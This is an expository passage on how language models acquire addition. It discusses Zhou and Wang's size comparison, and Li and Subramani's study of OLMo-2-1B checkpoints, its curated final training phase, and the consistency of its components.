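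Size seems to matter less when a network trains only on sums. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not significantly better at arithmetic. But they used different learning rates for different sizes and found the two smallest models hard to train, so this comparison does not isolate size either. They also measured only the models' answers and did not examine their internal workings.

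### The last phase of training in OLMo 2

Checkpoints from a single training run have the same size and architecture but differ in training data. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.2 billion parameters. Eight came from the main phase, which used about 4 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The other two came from separate runs of a final phase, each with about 51 billion tokens of curated data.

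The model got 2 percent of two-digit additions right at the end of the main phase and 37 percent right after the final phase. The curated data made up little more than 1 percent of all the text the model was trained on.

The curated data included far more mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on these models, describes synthetic data made to fix weaknesses in mathematics. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists several sets of problems that other language models generated, along with the training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems.

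This makes the data the most likely cause of the improvement, but the final phase also lowered the learning rate to zero. The model's accuracy also rose on tasks without arithmetic, from 27 to 60 percent on easy science questions and from 38 to 98 percent on questions about the colours of objects in a short passage. The model may therefore have improved at addition partly by learning to answer questions in the expected form. Running the final phase without the mathematical data would separate these explanations.

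Li and Subramani also looked for components that the model uses consistently. For each prompt, they picked the 10 percent of attention heads and MLP layers with the largest estimated effect, then measured what share of these recurred in at least 95 percent of prompts for the same task. The share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44 to 67 percent depending on the task. For addition, it was 7 to 19 percent in the rest of the main phase. The model could hardly add during that time, so these components were not a working addition circuit, and the falling share is not evidence of how one forms. The two checkpoints from the final phase are better places to look for such a circuit, but the researchers did not examine how the model adds at those checkpoints.
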